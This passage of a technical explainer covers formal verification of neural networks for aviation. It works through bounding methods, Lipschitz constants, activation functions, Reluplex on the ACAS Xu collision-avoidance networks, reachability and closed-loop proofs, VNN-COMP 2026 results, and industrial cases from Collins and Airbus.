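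h1 ≤ ½·(x1 − x2 + 1)

h2 ≤ ½·(x1 + x2)

y ≤ x1 + ½

The x2 terms cancel, and since x1 is at most 1, y is at most 1.5. That is still above 1.2.

Splitting on the activation patterns gives the exact maximum of y. Within one pattern y is linear, and a linear formula over a flat-sided region takes its largest value at a corner. The table of pieces lists every corner, and the largest value of y at any of them is 1. So y never exceeds 1, and the requirement holds for all the infinitely many inputs in the square.

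A splitting method does not always have to check every activation pattern. Suppose it first splits only on h1. If h1 is off, the relaxation of h2 gives y ≤ ½·(x1 + x2) ≤ 1, and this case needs no more splitting. If h1 is on, the same relaxation gives only y ≤ 1.5, so the method splits again on h2 and gets y ≤ 1 in both cases. It has then checked three cases instead of four. Kwiatkowska and Zhang describe this combination of splitting and quickly computed bounds, called branch and bound, in *When to Trust AI*. Many of the verification tools in the next section are based on it.

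### Why the cheaper bounds are loose

Interval arithmetic does not track the dependency between neurons that share an input. The first neuron reaches 1 only when x2 is 0, and the second only when x2 is 1. The method still adds the two maxima, even though no input makes both neurons reach 1.

The triangle relaxation keeps x2 consistent, but it loses precision because it treats each ReLU separately and allows outputs that are too large. At (1, 0.5), both sums are 0.5, so each neuron returns 0.5 and the total is 1. The relaxation allows each neuron to return up to 0.75, which gives a total of 1.5.

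The excess builds up in deeper networks. Tsay shows that the width of a neuron's range is the sum of the widths of its inputs, each multiplied by the size of its weight. If 100 neurons feed the next layer through weights of size 0.1, each layer can widen the ranges tenfold.

A relaxation that handles several neurons together loses less precision. Treating h1 and h2 jointly would give exactly 1 here. But Mao and colleagues prove that no such relaxation is exact for every network, however many neurons in a layer it combines. In their example, a layer with two outputs can produce (2, 0) and (0, 2) but never (1, 1). Any convex region (one with no dents) that contains the first two points also contains (1, 1), their midpoint. The next layer returns 0 at (1, 1), so the relaxation gives a minimum of 0 when the true minimum is 1. They show that this error can be arbitrarily large, and that relaxations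 spanning any fixed number of layers have the same defect. Splitting the input into smaller regions restores exact answers.

A loose bound can still be tight enough to prove a property. Kwiatkowska and Zhang work through a network with four hidden neurons whose first output must never be less than its second. Their relaxation puts the first output between 0 and 7, although its true maximum is 6, and interval arithmetic would give 8. The overestimate does not affect the proof, because the first output is never below 0 and the second is never above 0. Likewise, the relaxation alone would be enough to verify a limit of 1.6 on the invented network.

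### Finding the fault

The faulty network differs only in its first neuron, h1 = max(0, x1 − 3·x2 + 1). Its sum ranges from −2 to 2, and the three methods give these upper bounds:

| Method | Original network | Faulty network |
|---|---|---|
| Interval arithmetic | 2 | 3 |
| Linear relaxation | 1.5 | 2.5 |
| Splitting on activation patterns | 1 | 2 |

The first two methods cannot show which networks meet the requirement, because all four of their bounds are above the limit of 1.2. A bound above the limit may mean a real violation or only that the bound is loose.

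Splitting the analysis by which neurons are on resolves the question. With both neurons on, y = 2·x1 − 2·x2, and with only h1 on, y = x1 − 3·x2 + 1. Both formulas reach 2 at the corner (1, 0). With only h2 on, y is at most 1, and with both off it is 0. The engineer can now run the program on (1, 0), and it will return 2.

The formulas also give every input that fails. Solving each one for outputs above 1.2 gives a four-sided region with corners (0.2, 0), (1, 0), (1, 0.4) and (0.8, 0.2), which is the 12% of the square mentioned in the previous section. An engineer could use this region to choose new training examples or to decide which inputs the system must reject.

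### Sensitivity and the Lipschitz constant

Sensors are never exact, so engineers also need to know how far the output moves when the input is slightly wrong. Sensitivity is the ratio of the change in output to the change in input. The Lipschitz constant is the largest such ratio between any two inputs in the domain. Luo, McDermott and O'Riordan (2026), in *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning*, define it through the condition

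‖f(u) − f(v)‖ ≤ K·‖u − v‖ for all inputs u and v

where the bars denote ordinary straight-line distance and the Lipschitz constant is the smallest K that works.

The Lipschitz constant of a ReLU network is the steepness of its steepest linear piece. The steepness of a piece is the square root of the sum of its squared slopes.

| h1, h2 | Original network | Steepness | Faulty network | Steepness |
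|---|---|---|---|---|
| on, on | 2·x1 − 1 | 2 | 2·x1 − 2·x2 | 2.83 |
| on, off | x1 − x2 | 1.41 | x1 − 3·x2 + 1 | 3.16 |
| off, on | x1 + x2 − 1 | 1.41 | x1 + x2 − 1 | 1.41 |
| off, off | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The constant is 2 for the original network and 3.16 for the faulty one. If the original network's input is wrong by a distance of 0.05, its output is wrong by at most 0.1.

With a Lipschitz constant, a few tests can also prove a bound on the network's output. When the input square is divided into nine equal squares and the original network is tested at the centre of each, the highest output is 0.667. No input is more than 0.236 from the nearest centre and the Lipschitz constant is 2, so y cannot exceed 0.667 + 2 × 0.236 = 1.14, which is below the limit of 1.2. The method is impractical with many inputs, because three test values for each of 784 pixels would require 3⁷⁸⁴ tests.

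Large networks have too many pieces to analyse this way, and Luo and his co-authors note that computing the exact Lipschitz constant is NP-hard, which means that the running time of every known method explodes in the worst cases. The usual shortcut is to multiply the norms of the weight matrices. A matrix's norm is the most it can stretch any input, so the product is an upper limit on how much the whole network can stretch one, provided that the activation function never has a slope steeper than 1.

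In the original network, the hidden and output layers each stretch by √2, and the product, 2, happens to be exact. In the faulty network, the norms are 3.24 and 1.41, and their product is 4.58, about 45% more than the true 3.16. Multiplying the norms assumes that the output each layer stretches most lines up with the direction the next layer stretches most, and that no ReLU along the way is off. Luo and colleagues cite a calculation for large layers with randomly oriented weights, in which the product is too large by a factor of about π for each layer after the first. For ten layers that is a factor of about 30,000, though the layers of a trained network are not independent.

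Some methods use relaxations to get tighter bounds on the Lipschitz constant, but they need more computation. Others estimate the constant by sampling the slope at many inputs and taking the maximum. This estimate can fall below the true value, so it cannot support a proof.

A separate slope for each input is often more useful to a safety engineer than one overall constant. In the original network, the slope for x1 is always 2, 1 or 0, so the output never falls when x1 rises. Physical systems often have requirements of this kind. For example, an estimate of braking distance should not fall as speed rises. The slope for x2 is −1 in one piece and 1 in another, so the output can fall when x2 rises.

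In *Formal Analysis of Neural Network-based Systems in the Aircraft Domain*, Kouvaros, Kyono and colleagues from Boeing and Imperial College London analysed a network that predicts whether a landing aircraft will collide with another vehicle. They varied one of its eight inputs at a time around 50 situations that led to a collision. Changing the other vehicle's speed could reverse the prediction in three of the 50 situations, and changing any other input could do so in one. A difference this small is only weak evidence of which sensor matters most.

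EASA and the equipment maker Collins Aerospace have published a report on using formal methods to meet the agency's objectives for the stability of the learning algorithm and the trained model. Stability does not guarantee correctness, however. A network that returns 5 for every input is perfectly stable, with a Lipschitz constant of 0, but its output always violates the 1.2 limit.

### How the choice of activation function affects analysis

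Designers choose the activation function before training, and this choice determines which of these calculations are exact. In the table, a function saturates if it levels off for large positive or negative sums. The steepest slopes are from Luo and colleagues.

| Function | Formula | Saturation | Smoothness | Steepest slope | Bounding |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | max(0, z) | flat at 0 for negative sums | kink at 0 | 1 | exact after one split |
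| Leaky ReLU | max(α·z, z), with α small, such as 0.01 | none | kink at 0 | 1 | exact after one split |
| Sigmoid | 1/(1 + e^(−z)) | levels off at 0 and 1 | smooth | 0.25 | approximate |
| Tanh | (e^(2z) − 1)/(e^(2z) + 1) | levels off at −1 and 1 | smooth | 1 | approximate |
| GELU | z·Φ(z), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution | approaches 0 for large negative sums | smooth | about 1.13 | approximate |

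Leaky ReLU multiplies a negative sum by a small factor α instead of setting it to zero. *Deep ReLU Networks Have Surprisingly Few Activation Patterns* (2019) defines activation patterns for any piecewise linear activation function, so the piece-by-piece analysis also applies to Leaky ReLU. With α = 0.1, the piece of the invented network that was zero under ReLU becomes 0.2·x1 − 0.1, and the network's maximum output is still 1.

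In *Neural Network Verification with Branch-and-Bound for General Nonlinearities*, Shi, Jin and colleagues (2024) point out that a ReLU split at 0 becomes linear on both sides, whereas a smooth function stays curved wherever it is split. For tanh with sums between 0 and 1, a straight line joining the ends of the curve misses it by up to 0.08. Splitting the range at 0.5 cuts the error to about 0.02, and further splits shrink it without ever removing it. Splitting still roughly doubled the number of difficult cases that Shi and colleagues' tool could prove on small sigmoid, tanh and GELU networks.

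S-shaped curves such as sigmoid and tanh bend one way below zero and the other way above it, so a line that bounds the curve over one range can cut through it over another. *Achieving the Tightest Relaxation of Sigmoids for Formal Verification* (2024) derives the tightest possible straight-line bounds for the sigmoid, but their benefit depends on having narrow ranges for the neurons' sums beforehand. GELU dips to about −0.17 near z = −0.75 before rising again, so an interval method that evaluated it only at the ends of the range from −1 to 0 would miss its lowest value.

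Networks with curved activation functions can also be harder in principle to check exactly than ReLU networks, for which the problem is NP-complete. According to *Iterated Narrow Networks* (2026), exact checking for several curved functions, including arctan and the Gaussian, is at least as hard as a class of problems believed to lie beyond NP. A version of the problem that does not require an exact answer is NP-complete for tanh, sigmoid and GELU.

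Saturation has one clear safety benefit. Tanh and sigmoid neurons have limited outputs, so a network built from them does too, whatever its input, and an engineer can calculate its limit from the output layer alone. A ReLU network continues along its last linear piece as its input grows, so its output can grow without limit. If a broken sensor sent x1 = 100 and x2 = 0 to the invented network, h1 would be 100, h2 would be 99, and the command would be 199. The saturated network's output would probably be just as meaningless, but it would stay within a known range. A designer can get the same protection for a ReLU network by limiting its inputs or output in ordinary code.

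The functions also differ on a real processor. ReLU takes one comparison, while the smooth functions need exponentials or other approximations. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025) lists 57 properties that activation functions should have, of which only 44 hold in limited-precision code. ReLU and leaky ReLU are therefore easier choices when the aim is a proof, although they may not fit a smooth physical quantity as well. A later section compares activation functions on networks that replace collision-avoidance tables.

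### Neurons that never switch

Interval arithmetic sometimes shows that a neuron's state cannot change. Suppose the invented network had a third neuron, h3 = max(0, x1 + x2 − 3). Its sum lies between −3 and −1 over the whole square, so it is always off, and an engineer can delete it without changing any output. A neuron whose sum is never negative is always on and acts as a plain weighted sum. Tsay calls both kinds stable. Only unstable neurons, whose sums can be positive or negative, need splitting, and each one can double the number of cases.

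Testing alone cannot prove that a neuron is always off, because an untested input might switch it on. A range calculated from the weights can prove it because the range covers every input in the domain.

The answer depends on the operational design domain, though. If the domain grew so that x1 and x2 could reach 2, the sum in h3 would reach 1 and the neuron would switch on. Its weights would then affect the output, and the earlier evidence would not cover them. Deleting such neurons before approval is safer than keeping them, as long as the engineers repeat their checks on the smaller network.

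Always-off neurons can also appear by accident during training. A ReLU that is off for every training example has a slope of zero on all of them, so training cannot adjust its incoming weights and it may stay off permanently. Leaky ReLU avoids this because its slope is never zero.

### Training a network to be easier to analyse

Large weights and unstable neurons loosen the bounds, so a developer can train the network to avoid both. The simplest way is to add a penalty to the loss function for the total size of the weights. An L1 penalty, based on the sum of the weights' absolute values, drives many weights to zero and narrows the neurons' ranges.

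*An analysis of optimization problems involving ReLU neural networks* (2025) found that strong L1 penalties made networks less accurate, while moderate ones sometimes made them more accurate on new data. It also found that dropout, which switches off random neurons during training, made the later analysis slower.

*Pruning for efficient deterministic global optimization over trained ReLU neural networks* (2026) reports results for a network that models a chemical reformer. The task was to optimise a problem containing the network, which involves the same kind of search as finding the network's largest output. Removing individual weights after ordinary training made the search about 13,000 times faster and raised the average error by 0.04 percentage points. Adding a moderate L1 penalty during training made it 34,000 times faster but raised the error by 0.89 points. The strongest penalty raised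 the error by 13.81 points and made the search only 2,900 times faster. Most of the benefit therefore came from removing weights, and the penalty added little speed without also increasing the error.

Tsay uses training penalties that target the causes of the difficulty. One penalises the average width of the neurons' ranges. Another penalises each unstable neuron's distance from being stable, so training pushes the neuron towards the nearer side of zero. A third penalises the gap between the relaxation and the true output at training points. Compared with training without a penalty, these cut solving times by up to four orders of magnitude, and the networks stayed competitive in accuracy. The experiments used networks that approximate known functions, as many proposed aircraft networks do.

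Other methods limit the Lipschitz constant directly. Luo and colleagues describe several:

- Weight clipping forces every weight into a small range, such as −0.01 to 0.01. It is cheap but can stall training and weaken the network.
- Spectral normalisation divides each weight matrix by its norm, so that no layer can stretch its input.
- Orthogonality penalties push each matrix towards one that preserves distances.

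With any of these, the product of norms becomes a useful bound, because the developer has kept every factor near 1. But limiting steepness restricts what the network can represent. The original network has a slope of 2 in one region, so no network with a Lipschitz constant of 1 can reproduce it. Under that limit, the input must move a distance of at least 1 for an output to change from 0 to 1. Developers have to set the limit from the physics of the task, and a tight limit may not suit a function that changes abruptly.

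Airbus has tried such remedies on a research prototype that predicts stresses in an aircraft structure from the loads on it. The network has 216 inputs, 81 outputs and two hidden layers of ReLU neurons. Ducoffe (2024), in the slides *Robustness Verification*, reports that about 45% of 1,000 test points were not locally stable, meaning that small changes to the loads could push a predicted stress outside its permitted band. The remedies she lists are extra training examples, limits on the weights, and certified training, which calculates bounds on the output during training and penalises any that leave the band. Using certified training on a separate network for each of the five most troublesome outputs reduced the rate of instability by a further 5–10%. This improvement is modest, and she presents the work as promising but unfinished.

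For developers who receive a finished network and cannot retrain it, *Optimization with Region-Reduced ReLU Neural Networks* (2026) describes compressing the network instead. Compression produces a new model, so test results for the old one no longer apply directly.

### Why reading the weights is not code review

In a code review, an engineer compares a line of code with the requirement it implements. An engineer cannot review a network's weights this way because individual weights do not correspond to requirements. In the invented network, the limit of 1.2 holds because of all nine numbers together.

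The faulty network's first neuron has a bias of 1, and the network's output at (1, 0) is too high. This does not show that the bias is wrong, because whether it is right depends on the other weights. If the output layer multiplied h1 by 0.5 instead of 1, the network would have a maximum output of 1 and meet the requirement with the same bias.

Two networks with different weights can also compute the same function. For example, multiplying a ReLU neuron's two input weights and bias by 10 and dividing its output weight by 10 leaves every output unchanged. Swapping the order of two neurons has no effect either. A reviewer comparing the two lists of weights would therefore see many differences even though the networks behave identically, while a single changed sign could alter the behaviour a great deal.

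An engineer can read the weights file for a few limited checks: that it is the approved version, that no value is missing or infinite, and that no weight is far larger than the rest. The closest equivalent to reviewing a line of code is comparing a linear piece with a requirement, as in the proof that y never exceeds 1. For a network with a few inputs, an engineer can also plot the pieces and check whether each slope makes physical sense. A network with thousands of neurons has too many pieces to inspect by hand, so a program has to search them for violations of a written requirement.

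## Formal proofs about trained networks

Formal verification means proving mathematically that a property holds for every input in a stated set. The previous section gave such a proof by hand for a network with two neurons. For larger networks, a program searches for a proof or a counterexample (an input that violates the property), and it may run out of time before finding either. The standard test case is a set of 45 small ReLU networks that choose turns for unmanned aircraft on a collision course.

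### The ACAS Xu networks

Large airliners carry a collision-avoidance system called TCAS, which tells the crew to climb or descend when another aircraft comes too close. ACAS X is its planned replacement. Its designers treat each encounter as a decision under uncertainty, calculate in advance how good each possible advisory would be, and store the scores in a table (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017, *Reluplex*). ACAS Xu, the version for unmanned aircraft, advises turns.

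ACAS Xu chooses its advisory from seven quantities: the distance to the other aircraft (the intruder), the direction to it, its relative heading, the speeds of the two aircraft, the time until they lose vertical separation, and the previous advisory. The possible advisories are "clear of conflict", weak left, weak right, strong left and strong right. A weak turn is 1.5 degrees per second and a strong turn is 3 degrees per second. The system scores each advisory and issues the one with the lowest score.

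The table is too large for an aircraft's computer. In *On the Applicability of Safety Nets*, a study from the German Aerospace Center, Christensen, Stefani and colleagues (2026) put the raw scores at hundreds of gigabytes. Even after being thinned by a factor of about 180, the horizontal table takes more than 2 gigabytes, while the latest flight management computers from GE Aerospace have 512 megabytes of memory.

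Developers therefore trained neural networks to reproduce the scores. They started with one network and then switched to 45, which shortens the calculation. Each network covers one combination of one of nine values for the time until loss of vertical separation and one of five previous advisories. It takes the other five quantities as inputs, passes them through six hidden layers of 50 ReLU neurons, and returns five scores. One network has 13,305 weights and biases. At four bytes each, all 45 networks need about 2.4 megabytes, which is consistent with the less than 3 megabytes that Katz and colleagues report.

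Unlike a table, which has a finite number of entries, a network returns scores for every input between them. Engineers had tested the collision-avoidance logic in 1.5 million simulated encounters, but Katz and colleagues point out that such tests cannot rule out a wrong advisory between the simulated points.

### How Reluplex searches

Katz and colleagues wrote the program Reluplex to close this gap. The engineer specifies the input ranges and the outputs that would violate the requirement, and the program searches for an input in those ranges that produces such an output. If none exists, the network meets the requirement throughout those ranges.

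Without activation functions, all the conditions would be linear, and the simplex method, a standard linear programming algorithm, could determine whether they can all hold at once. Simplex keeps a current value for every variable. When a value lies outside its permitted range, the algorithm moves it back and adjusts other values so that the equations still hold. A ReLU is not linear, and a crude way to handle this is to solve a separate linear problem for every combination of neurons on and off, of which an ACAS Xu network has 2³⁰⁰, or about 10⁹⁰.

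Reluplex gives each ReLU neuron two variables, one for its weighted sum and one for its output, and temporarily allows the output to differ from the value that the sum determines. Katz and colleagues demonstrate this on a network with one input x between 0 and 1, two ReLU neurons whose weighted sums are x and −x, and an output y that adds the two neurons' outputs. The task is to find an x for which y is at least 0.5.

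1. All values start at 0. Since y is too low, the algorithm sets it to 0.5.
2. The neurons' outputs must add up to y, so the algorithm raises the first neuron's output to 0.5.
3. The first neuron now has a sum of 0 and an output of 0.5, which breaks the ReLU rule. The algorithm raises the sum to 0.5.
4. That sum equals x, so x becomes 0.5 and the second neuron's sum becomes −0.5. Its output is already 0, as the rule requires.

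All the conditions now hold, and x = 0.5 is the answer. The algorithm never had to treat "on" and "off" as separate cases.

The program splits on a neuron only after trying to repair it five times without success. Each split narrows the ranges of other variables, which can make more neurons stable. Katz and colleagues often found that splitting on about 10% of the neurons narrowed the ranges enough to make all the rest stable. The program also works out which split caused a contradiction. If it has made eight nested splits and the contradiction comes from the fifth, it can discard the last three at once.

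General-purpose solvers did much worse than Reluplex. Katz and colleagues gave five established solvers eight simple queries about two of the networks, with a limit of four hours per query. The best, the optimisation program Gurobi, answered three. Reluplex answered all eight, taking at most 93 seconds for each. *Conv-Reluplex* (2026) extends Reluplex to convolutional networks, the kind most often used for images.

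### Why the problem is NP-complete

A problem is in the class NP if a computer can quickly check a proposed solution. Finding a counterexample is in NP because a computer can check one by running the network once. The hardest problems in NP are called NP-complete. A fast method for any of them would give a fast method for all of them, but nobody has found one.

Katz and colleagues prove that verifying a ReLU network is NP-complete by turning a known NP-complete puzzle into a network. The puzzle, 3-SAT, is a list of clauses such as "A or B or not C", and the task is to choose true or false for each variable so that every clause is true. With 1 for true and 0 for false, one ReLU neuron can evaluate the clause:

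t = 1 − max(0, 1 − A − B − (1 − C))

For the clause "A or B or not C", the result t is 0 if A and B are 0 and C is 1, and otherwise 1. An output neuron adds up the t's for all the clauses. With n clauses, the output can reach n only if some choice of values makes every clause true. A program that could quickly decide whether the output can reach n could therefore quickly solve any puzzle of this kind.

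Network inputs can also lie between 0 and 1, and setting every variable to 0.5 would satisfy every clause. The formula that Katz and colleagues print to exclude such values does not exclude 0.5. The theorem still holds, because the formula can be replaced with A − max(0, 2A − 1). Between 0 and 1, this expression is zero only when A is 0 or 1, and the query can require it to be zero for every variable.

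NP-completeness concerns the worst cases. Many practical queries are easy, but no tool can guarantee an answer in reasonable time for every network.

### Ten properties of the collision-avoidance networks

Katz and colleagues checked ten properties, some on most of the networks and others on one.

| Property | Networks | Result | Hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Intruder distant and much slower: the score for "clear of conflict" is at most 1,500 | 45 | 41 proved, 4 timed out | 110 |
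| 2. Same intruder: "clear of conflict" never has the worst score | 36 | 1 proved, 35 violated | 23 |
| 3. Intruder directly ahead and approaching: never "clear of conflict" | 42 | all proved | 7.8 |
| 4. Intruder directly ahead, moving away more slowly than the aircraft behind: never "clear of conflict" | 42 | all proved | 3.5 |
| 5. Intruder near and approaching from the left: "strong right" | 1 | proved | 5.4 |
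| 6. Intruder sufficiently far away: "clear of conflict" | 1 | proved | 50 |
| 7. Large vertical separation: never a strong turn | 1 | timed out | – |
| 8. Large vertical separation after "weak left": "clear of conflict" or "weak left" | 1 | violated | 11 |
| 9. Intruder near after "weak right": "strong left" | 1 | proved | 28 |
| 10. Intruder far away after "strong left": "clear of conflict" | 1 | proved | 5.5 |

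The counterexample to property 8 was a real fault. The network disagreed with the table it was meant to reproduce, as simulations had also suggested, and the developers planned to retrain it. The 35 violations of property 2 instead exposed a mistake in the requirement, which is a matter for validation. The networks strongly favour repeating the previous advisory, so after a turn they may give "clear of conflict" the worst score even when the intruder is far away. Katz and colleagues report that this later turned out to be acceptable behaviour.

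The proved properties are also narrower than their wording suggests. Property 3 applies when the intruder is between 1,500 and 1,800 feet ahead, almost exactly head-on, with one aircraft flying at 980 feet a second or more and the other at 960 or more. They would meet in less than a second, so a turn could hardly help. The proof rules out an absurd advisory at that point but does not cover the earlier moments when an advisory could prevent a collision.

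Katz and colleagues also tested local robustness, meaning that the advisory stays the same when each input changes by up to δ. They tried five values of δ at each of five input points. For one point, they found a counterexample at δ = 0.05 and proved robustness at 0.025. For another, the network was robust at every value, but the proof took 6 seconds at δ = 0.01 and about four hours at 0.1, because more neurons can be either active or inactive over a larger region. Proving robustness for all input points at once requires two copies of the network, one for the original input and one for the altered input, and they managed this only for small networks.

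### Later methods

Many later tools use a different formulation of the same search. Kouvaros and colleagues use one in their verifier, Venus, which gives each ReLU a switch d that must be 0 or 1. For a neuron with a sum z between l (below zero) and u (above zero), its output h must satisfy

h ≥ 0, h ≥ z, h ≤ u·d, h ≤ z − l·(1 − d)

If d is 1, the conditions force h to equal z, and if d is 0, they force h to be 0. An optimisation program then searches over the switches. If d can take any value between 0 and 1, the same four conditions give the triangle relaxation from the previous section. These programs use that relaxation to obtain quick bounds during the search.

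Reachability analysis works forwards. It calculates the set of all outputs that a network can produce from a set of inputs, and the engineer compares that set with the requirement. One common way to describe the sets is the star set, which consists of a centre c, direction vectors v1, v2 and so on, and linear inequalities on the distances α1, α2 and so on along them:

point = c + α1·v1 + α2·v2 + …

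A layer's weights and biases change the star's centre and vectors but not the inequalities on the α's. A ReLU that can be either on or off splits the star in two, and each part gains one inequality.

On the faulty network from the earlier sections, the input square is a star centred at (0, 0), with α1 = x1 and α2 = x2, both between 0 and 1. Applying the weights gives the two sums 1 + α1 − 3·α2 and −1 + α1 + α2. Where both neurons are on, the output is 2·α1 − 2·α2. Adding the inequality "output above 1.2" leaves a region of α values. Because the α's are the original inputs, this region is the set of failing inputs for that activation pattern. NNV, a star-set tool from Vanderbilt University, can construct the complete set of counterexamples in this way.

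Exact reachability produces up to one star for each activation pattern, so the number of stars can explode just as the number of cases does in splitting. The tools therefore also have approximate modes, which enclose a bent ReLU in a larger, simpler set. Zonotopes are a kind of set that needs less computation, in which each α varies between −1 and 1 independently of the others. Christensen and colleagues mention a study that used star sets to check whether the compressed networks preserve the structure of the ACAS Xu advisories. The next section covers checking complete agreement with a table.

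### Proofs about the network and the aircraft together

The ten properties concern single advisories. A sequence of sensible advisories could still end in a collision, because each one changes the geometry that the network uses to choose the next. A closed-loop proof covers the network and the aircraft's motion together. Christensen and colleagues trace the first such proofs for collision-avoidance networks to work on HCAS and VCAS, simplified open-source systems for horizontal and vertical avoidance.

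Such a proof can work as follows:

1. Divide the possible relative positions and headings into small cells.
2. For each cell, use a verification tool to find every advisory that the network could issue anywhere inside it.
3. For each of those advisories, calculate every cell that the aircraft could reach in the next time step.
4. Repeat this from the cells reached, and check that no path enters the cells that count as a collision.

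If no path reaches a collision cell, the proof covers every encounter in the model, including those that nobody thought to simulate. But when a cell lies on the border between two advisories, the method treats both as possible throughout the cell. The calculated paths therefore spread more widely than the real ones and may reach a collision cell that no aircraft could reach. Smaller cells reduce this error but take longer to check. The result also depends on the model of motion, which in the open-source HCAS fixes the speeds of both aircraft at 200 feet per second.

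Kouvaros and colleagues note that checking behaviour over unlimited time is often undecidable, meaning no algorithm can answer in every case. Closed-loop tools usually check a limited number of time steps.

A safety certificate, a function of the system's state that marks out a safe region, can avoid this limit. If an engineer proves that no single step leads out of the region, a system that starts inside it never leaves. The certificate can be a neural network, and a verifier can check it together with the controller and the equations of motion. The 2026 contest for verification tools, described below, included 12 such problems with two to six state variables, and three tools solved them all. It also had 80 stability queries for a quadrotor controller. Two tools solved all 80, and the next best solved nine. Those queries modelled the quadrotor's motion with a small neural network that approximates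 the real dynamics, so the proofs hold for the approximation.

### How the tools compare

A verifier is sound if everything it reports as proved is true, and complete if, given enough time, it always finds a proof or a counterexample. Stony Brook University's *Verifying Neural Networks to Avoid Air-to-Air Collisions* introduces computer scientist Stanley Bak's evaluation of verification methods for collision avoidance. According to Christensen and colleagues, no tool in that evaluation was both complete and able to handle large networks. Each method offered a different trade-off between coverage and running time.

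The tools have since improved a great deal. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, report the latest round of a yearly contest. Eleven teams entered 13 tools, and the organisers ran them on rented computers of equal cost. A correct proof or counterexample earned 10 points, and an incorrect result carried a penalty of 150.

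The winner, α,β-CROWN, answered 3,164 of the main track's 3,373 queries, or 94%. It is a branch-and-bound tool that runs its calculations on a graphics processor. The table gives the best result for some of the query sets, counting both proofs and counterexamples as "solved".

| Networks | Weights and biases per network | Inputs | Queries | Solved by the best tool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 5 | 186 | 186 |
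| Taxiing controller joined to an image generator | 203,000 | 4 | 60 | 60 |
| Collins Aerospace networks for equipment life | 60,000 to 262,000 | 400 to 800 | 62 | 62 |
| VGG16 photograph classifier | 138 million | 150,528 | 18 | 18 |
| Tiny ImageNet photograph classifier | 3.6 million | 9,408 | 200 | 178 |
| CIFAR-100 photograph classifiers | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 3,072 | 200 | 160 |
| Traffic-sign classifiers with weights of mostly ±1 | 0.9 to 1.8 million | 2,700 to 12,000 | 45 | 36 |

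Three tools settled all 186 ACAS Xu queries within the limit of 116 seconds per query, proving 139 and refuting 47. PyRAT, from the French research institute CEA-List, took less than three seconds for property 1 on each of the 45 networks. Reluplex had taken an average of 2.7 hours on the 41 it could finish. Part of the speedup comes from faster hardware.

How hard a network is to verify depends on more than its size. VGG16 is by far the largest network in the table, but some of its queries allow only a single pixel to change, so most of its neurons cannot switch between active and inactive. The two vision transformers in the contest have fewer than 80,000 weights and biases each, but their architecture is more complicated, and α,β-CROWN settled only 123 of their 200 queries. The organisers of several image sets had also removed the images that simple methods could verify, so the percentages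 understate how many ordinary images a tool could handle.

Tests on six image classifiers that their developers had trained to be easy to verify give a better idea of how much computation verification takes. α,β-CROWN had up to 1,000 seconds for each of 60,000 queries, one per test image per network, and left 2,994 undecided. The most accurate network classified 85% of ordinary test images correctly, and the tool could prove robustness for 60%. The images were small photographs with ten possible labels. Both percentages would be far too low for a network that guides a landing.

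Some verifiers gave wrong results. NeuralSAT lost points for 94 results, nnenum for 58 and α,β-CROWN for one. Agate received 955 penalties because a late bug made its counterexamples invalid. One set of 100 queries consisted of 3-SAT puzzles with known answers, encoded as networks much as in the NP-completeness proof. These queries revealed 14 errors by SuperSimple, a deliberately basic tool, and one by CORA.

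The judges can check a claimed counterexample by running the network, but they cannot check a claimed proof that way. On the vision transformers, a tool called ACT reported that all 200 properties held, and it received full marks because nobody produced a counterexample. No other tool proved more than 123, and ACT lost points for ten results on other sets. Its 200 proofs may all be correct, but an aviation authority would have no reason to accept them on this evidence. Ladner and colleagues eventually want to require each tool to output a proof that a separate program can check.

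Independent proof checking would matter even more for tools such as Vibecheck, which came second and had no incorrect results. Two researchers at Stony Brook University produced it in two months with an AI coding tool. A proof checker could be short enough for engineers to review line by line, even if nobody had reviewed the verifier.

### Industrial networks with numerical inputs

Collins Aerospace supplied the contest's three networks for equipment life. They use a series of in-flight sensor readings to estimate how long a mechanical component will last, so that an airline can replace it when necessary instead of on a fixed schedule. Ladner and colleagues describe three kinds of property. Robustness properties limit how much the estimate may change when 2 to 16 inputs change by 5% to 40%. Monotonicity properties require the estimate to move in the right direction when readings shift by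 5% to 20%. The third kind requires the estimate to lie in an expected range whenever the inputs lie in given ranges. Seven tools settled all 62 queries, with 45 proofs and 17 counterexamples.

Proving a property over a wide range of inputs requires defining which inputs are possible. The simplest description of the ODD sets a minimum and a maximum for each input separately. This allows combinations that cannot occur, such as a cruising altitude with sea-level air pressure. A verifier may then report counterexamples that no aircraft could encounter, or fail to prove a property that holds for all real inputs. Engineers at Collins have therefore described the ODD by a convex hull, the smallest region without dents that contains all the recorded data points.

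Suppose the faulty network's inputs, x1 and x2, are readings of the same quantity from two sensors and never differ by more than 0.1. The full square contains (1, 0), where the output is 2. In the region where the readings differ by at most 0.1, the highest output is 1.1, at (0.1, 0), so the network meets its limit of 1.2 there.

A convex hull also suits the verifiers, because it takes only linear conditions to describe. A point x lies in the hull of the data points p1, …, pn if

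x = λ1·p1 + … + λn·pn, with every λ at least 0 and all of them adding up to 1

The hull can still contain impossible inputs, since the average of two real situations may not be real. It can also leave out rare but real inputs that the recordings missed. If one of the two sensors failed and returned 0, the input could be (1, 0), which lies outside the band, so the proof would not cover it. The aircraft would need a separate check that rejects such inputs.

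Airbus has applied proofs of local stability, the property described in the previous section, to its stress-prediction network, which replaces a slow engineering calculation. Ducoffe first runs a quick search for counterexamples, then tries to prove the remaining cases with a linear relaxation, and uses an exact solver, the slowest method, on whatever is left. In her results, the quick search found every unstable case and few points reached the exact solver, which greatly reduced the computing time. Exact solving is realistic here because the network has only 165 hidden neurons, but Ducoffe notes that it does not scale to larger networks.

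Kouvaros and colleagues analysed a similar-sized network that predicts landing collisions, and Venus resolved every query about it in less than a second. When each of the eight inputs could change by up to 1.5, the prediction stayed the same around all 50 safe situations but around only 45 of the 50 collision situations. The researchers suspect that some of the five reversals are correct, because a large enough change in position or speed can turn a collision into a miss. The property is valid only if the right answer stays the same throughout the range of allowed changes.

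### Networks that read images

The same Boeing and Imperial College team tried to verify an image classifier that recognises vehicles and people, so that an approaching aircraft can detect obstacles. The classifier has about 100,000 neurons and takes images of 255 by 255 pixels in three colours, or 195,075 inputs. The team had to rewrite part of Venus before it could handle the network. They picked 20 correctly classified images, let every pixel value change by up to a set amount, and limited each query to two hours.

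| Largest change per pixel value | Proved robust | Counterexample found | Timed out |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 20 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.001 | 6 | 2 | 12 |
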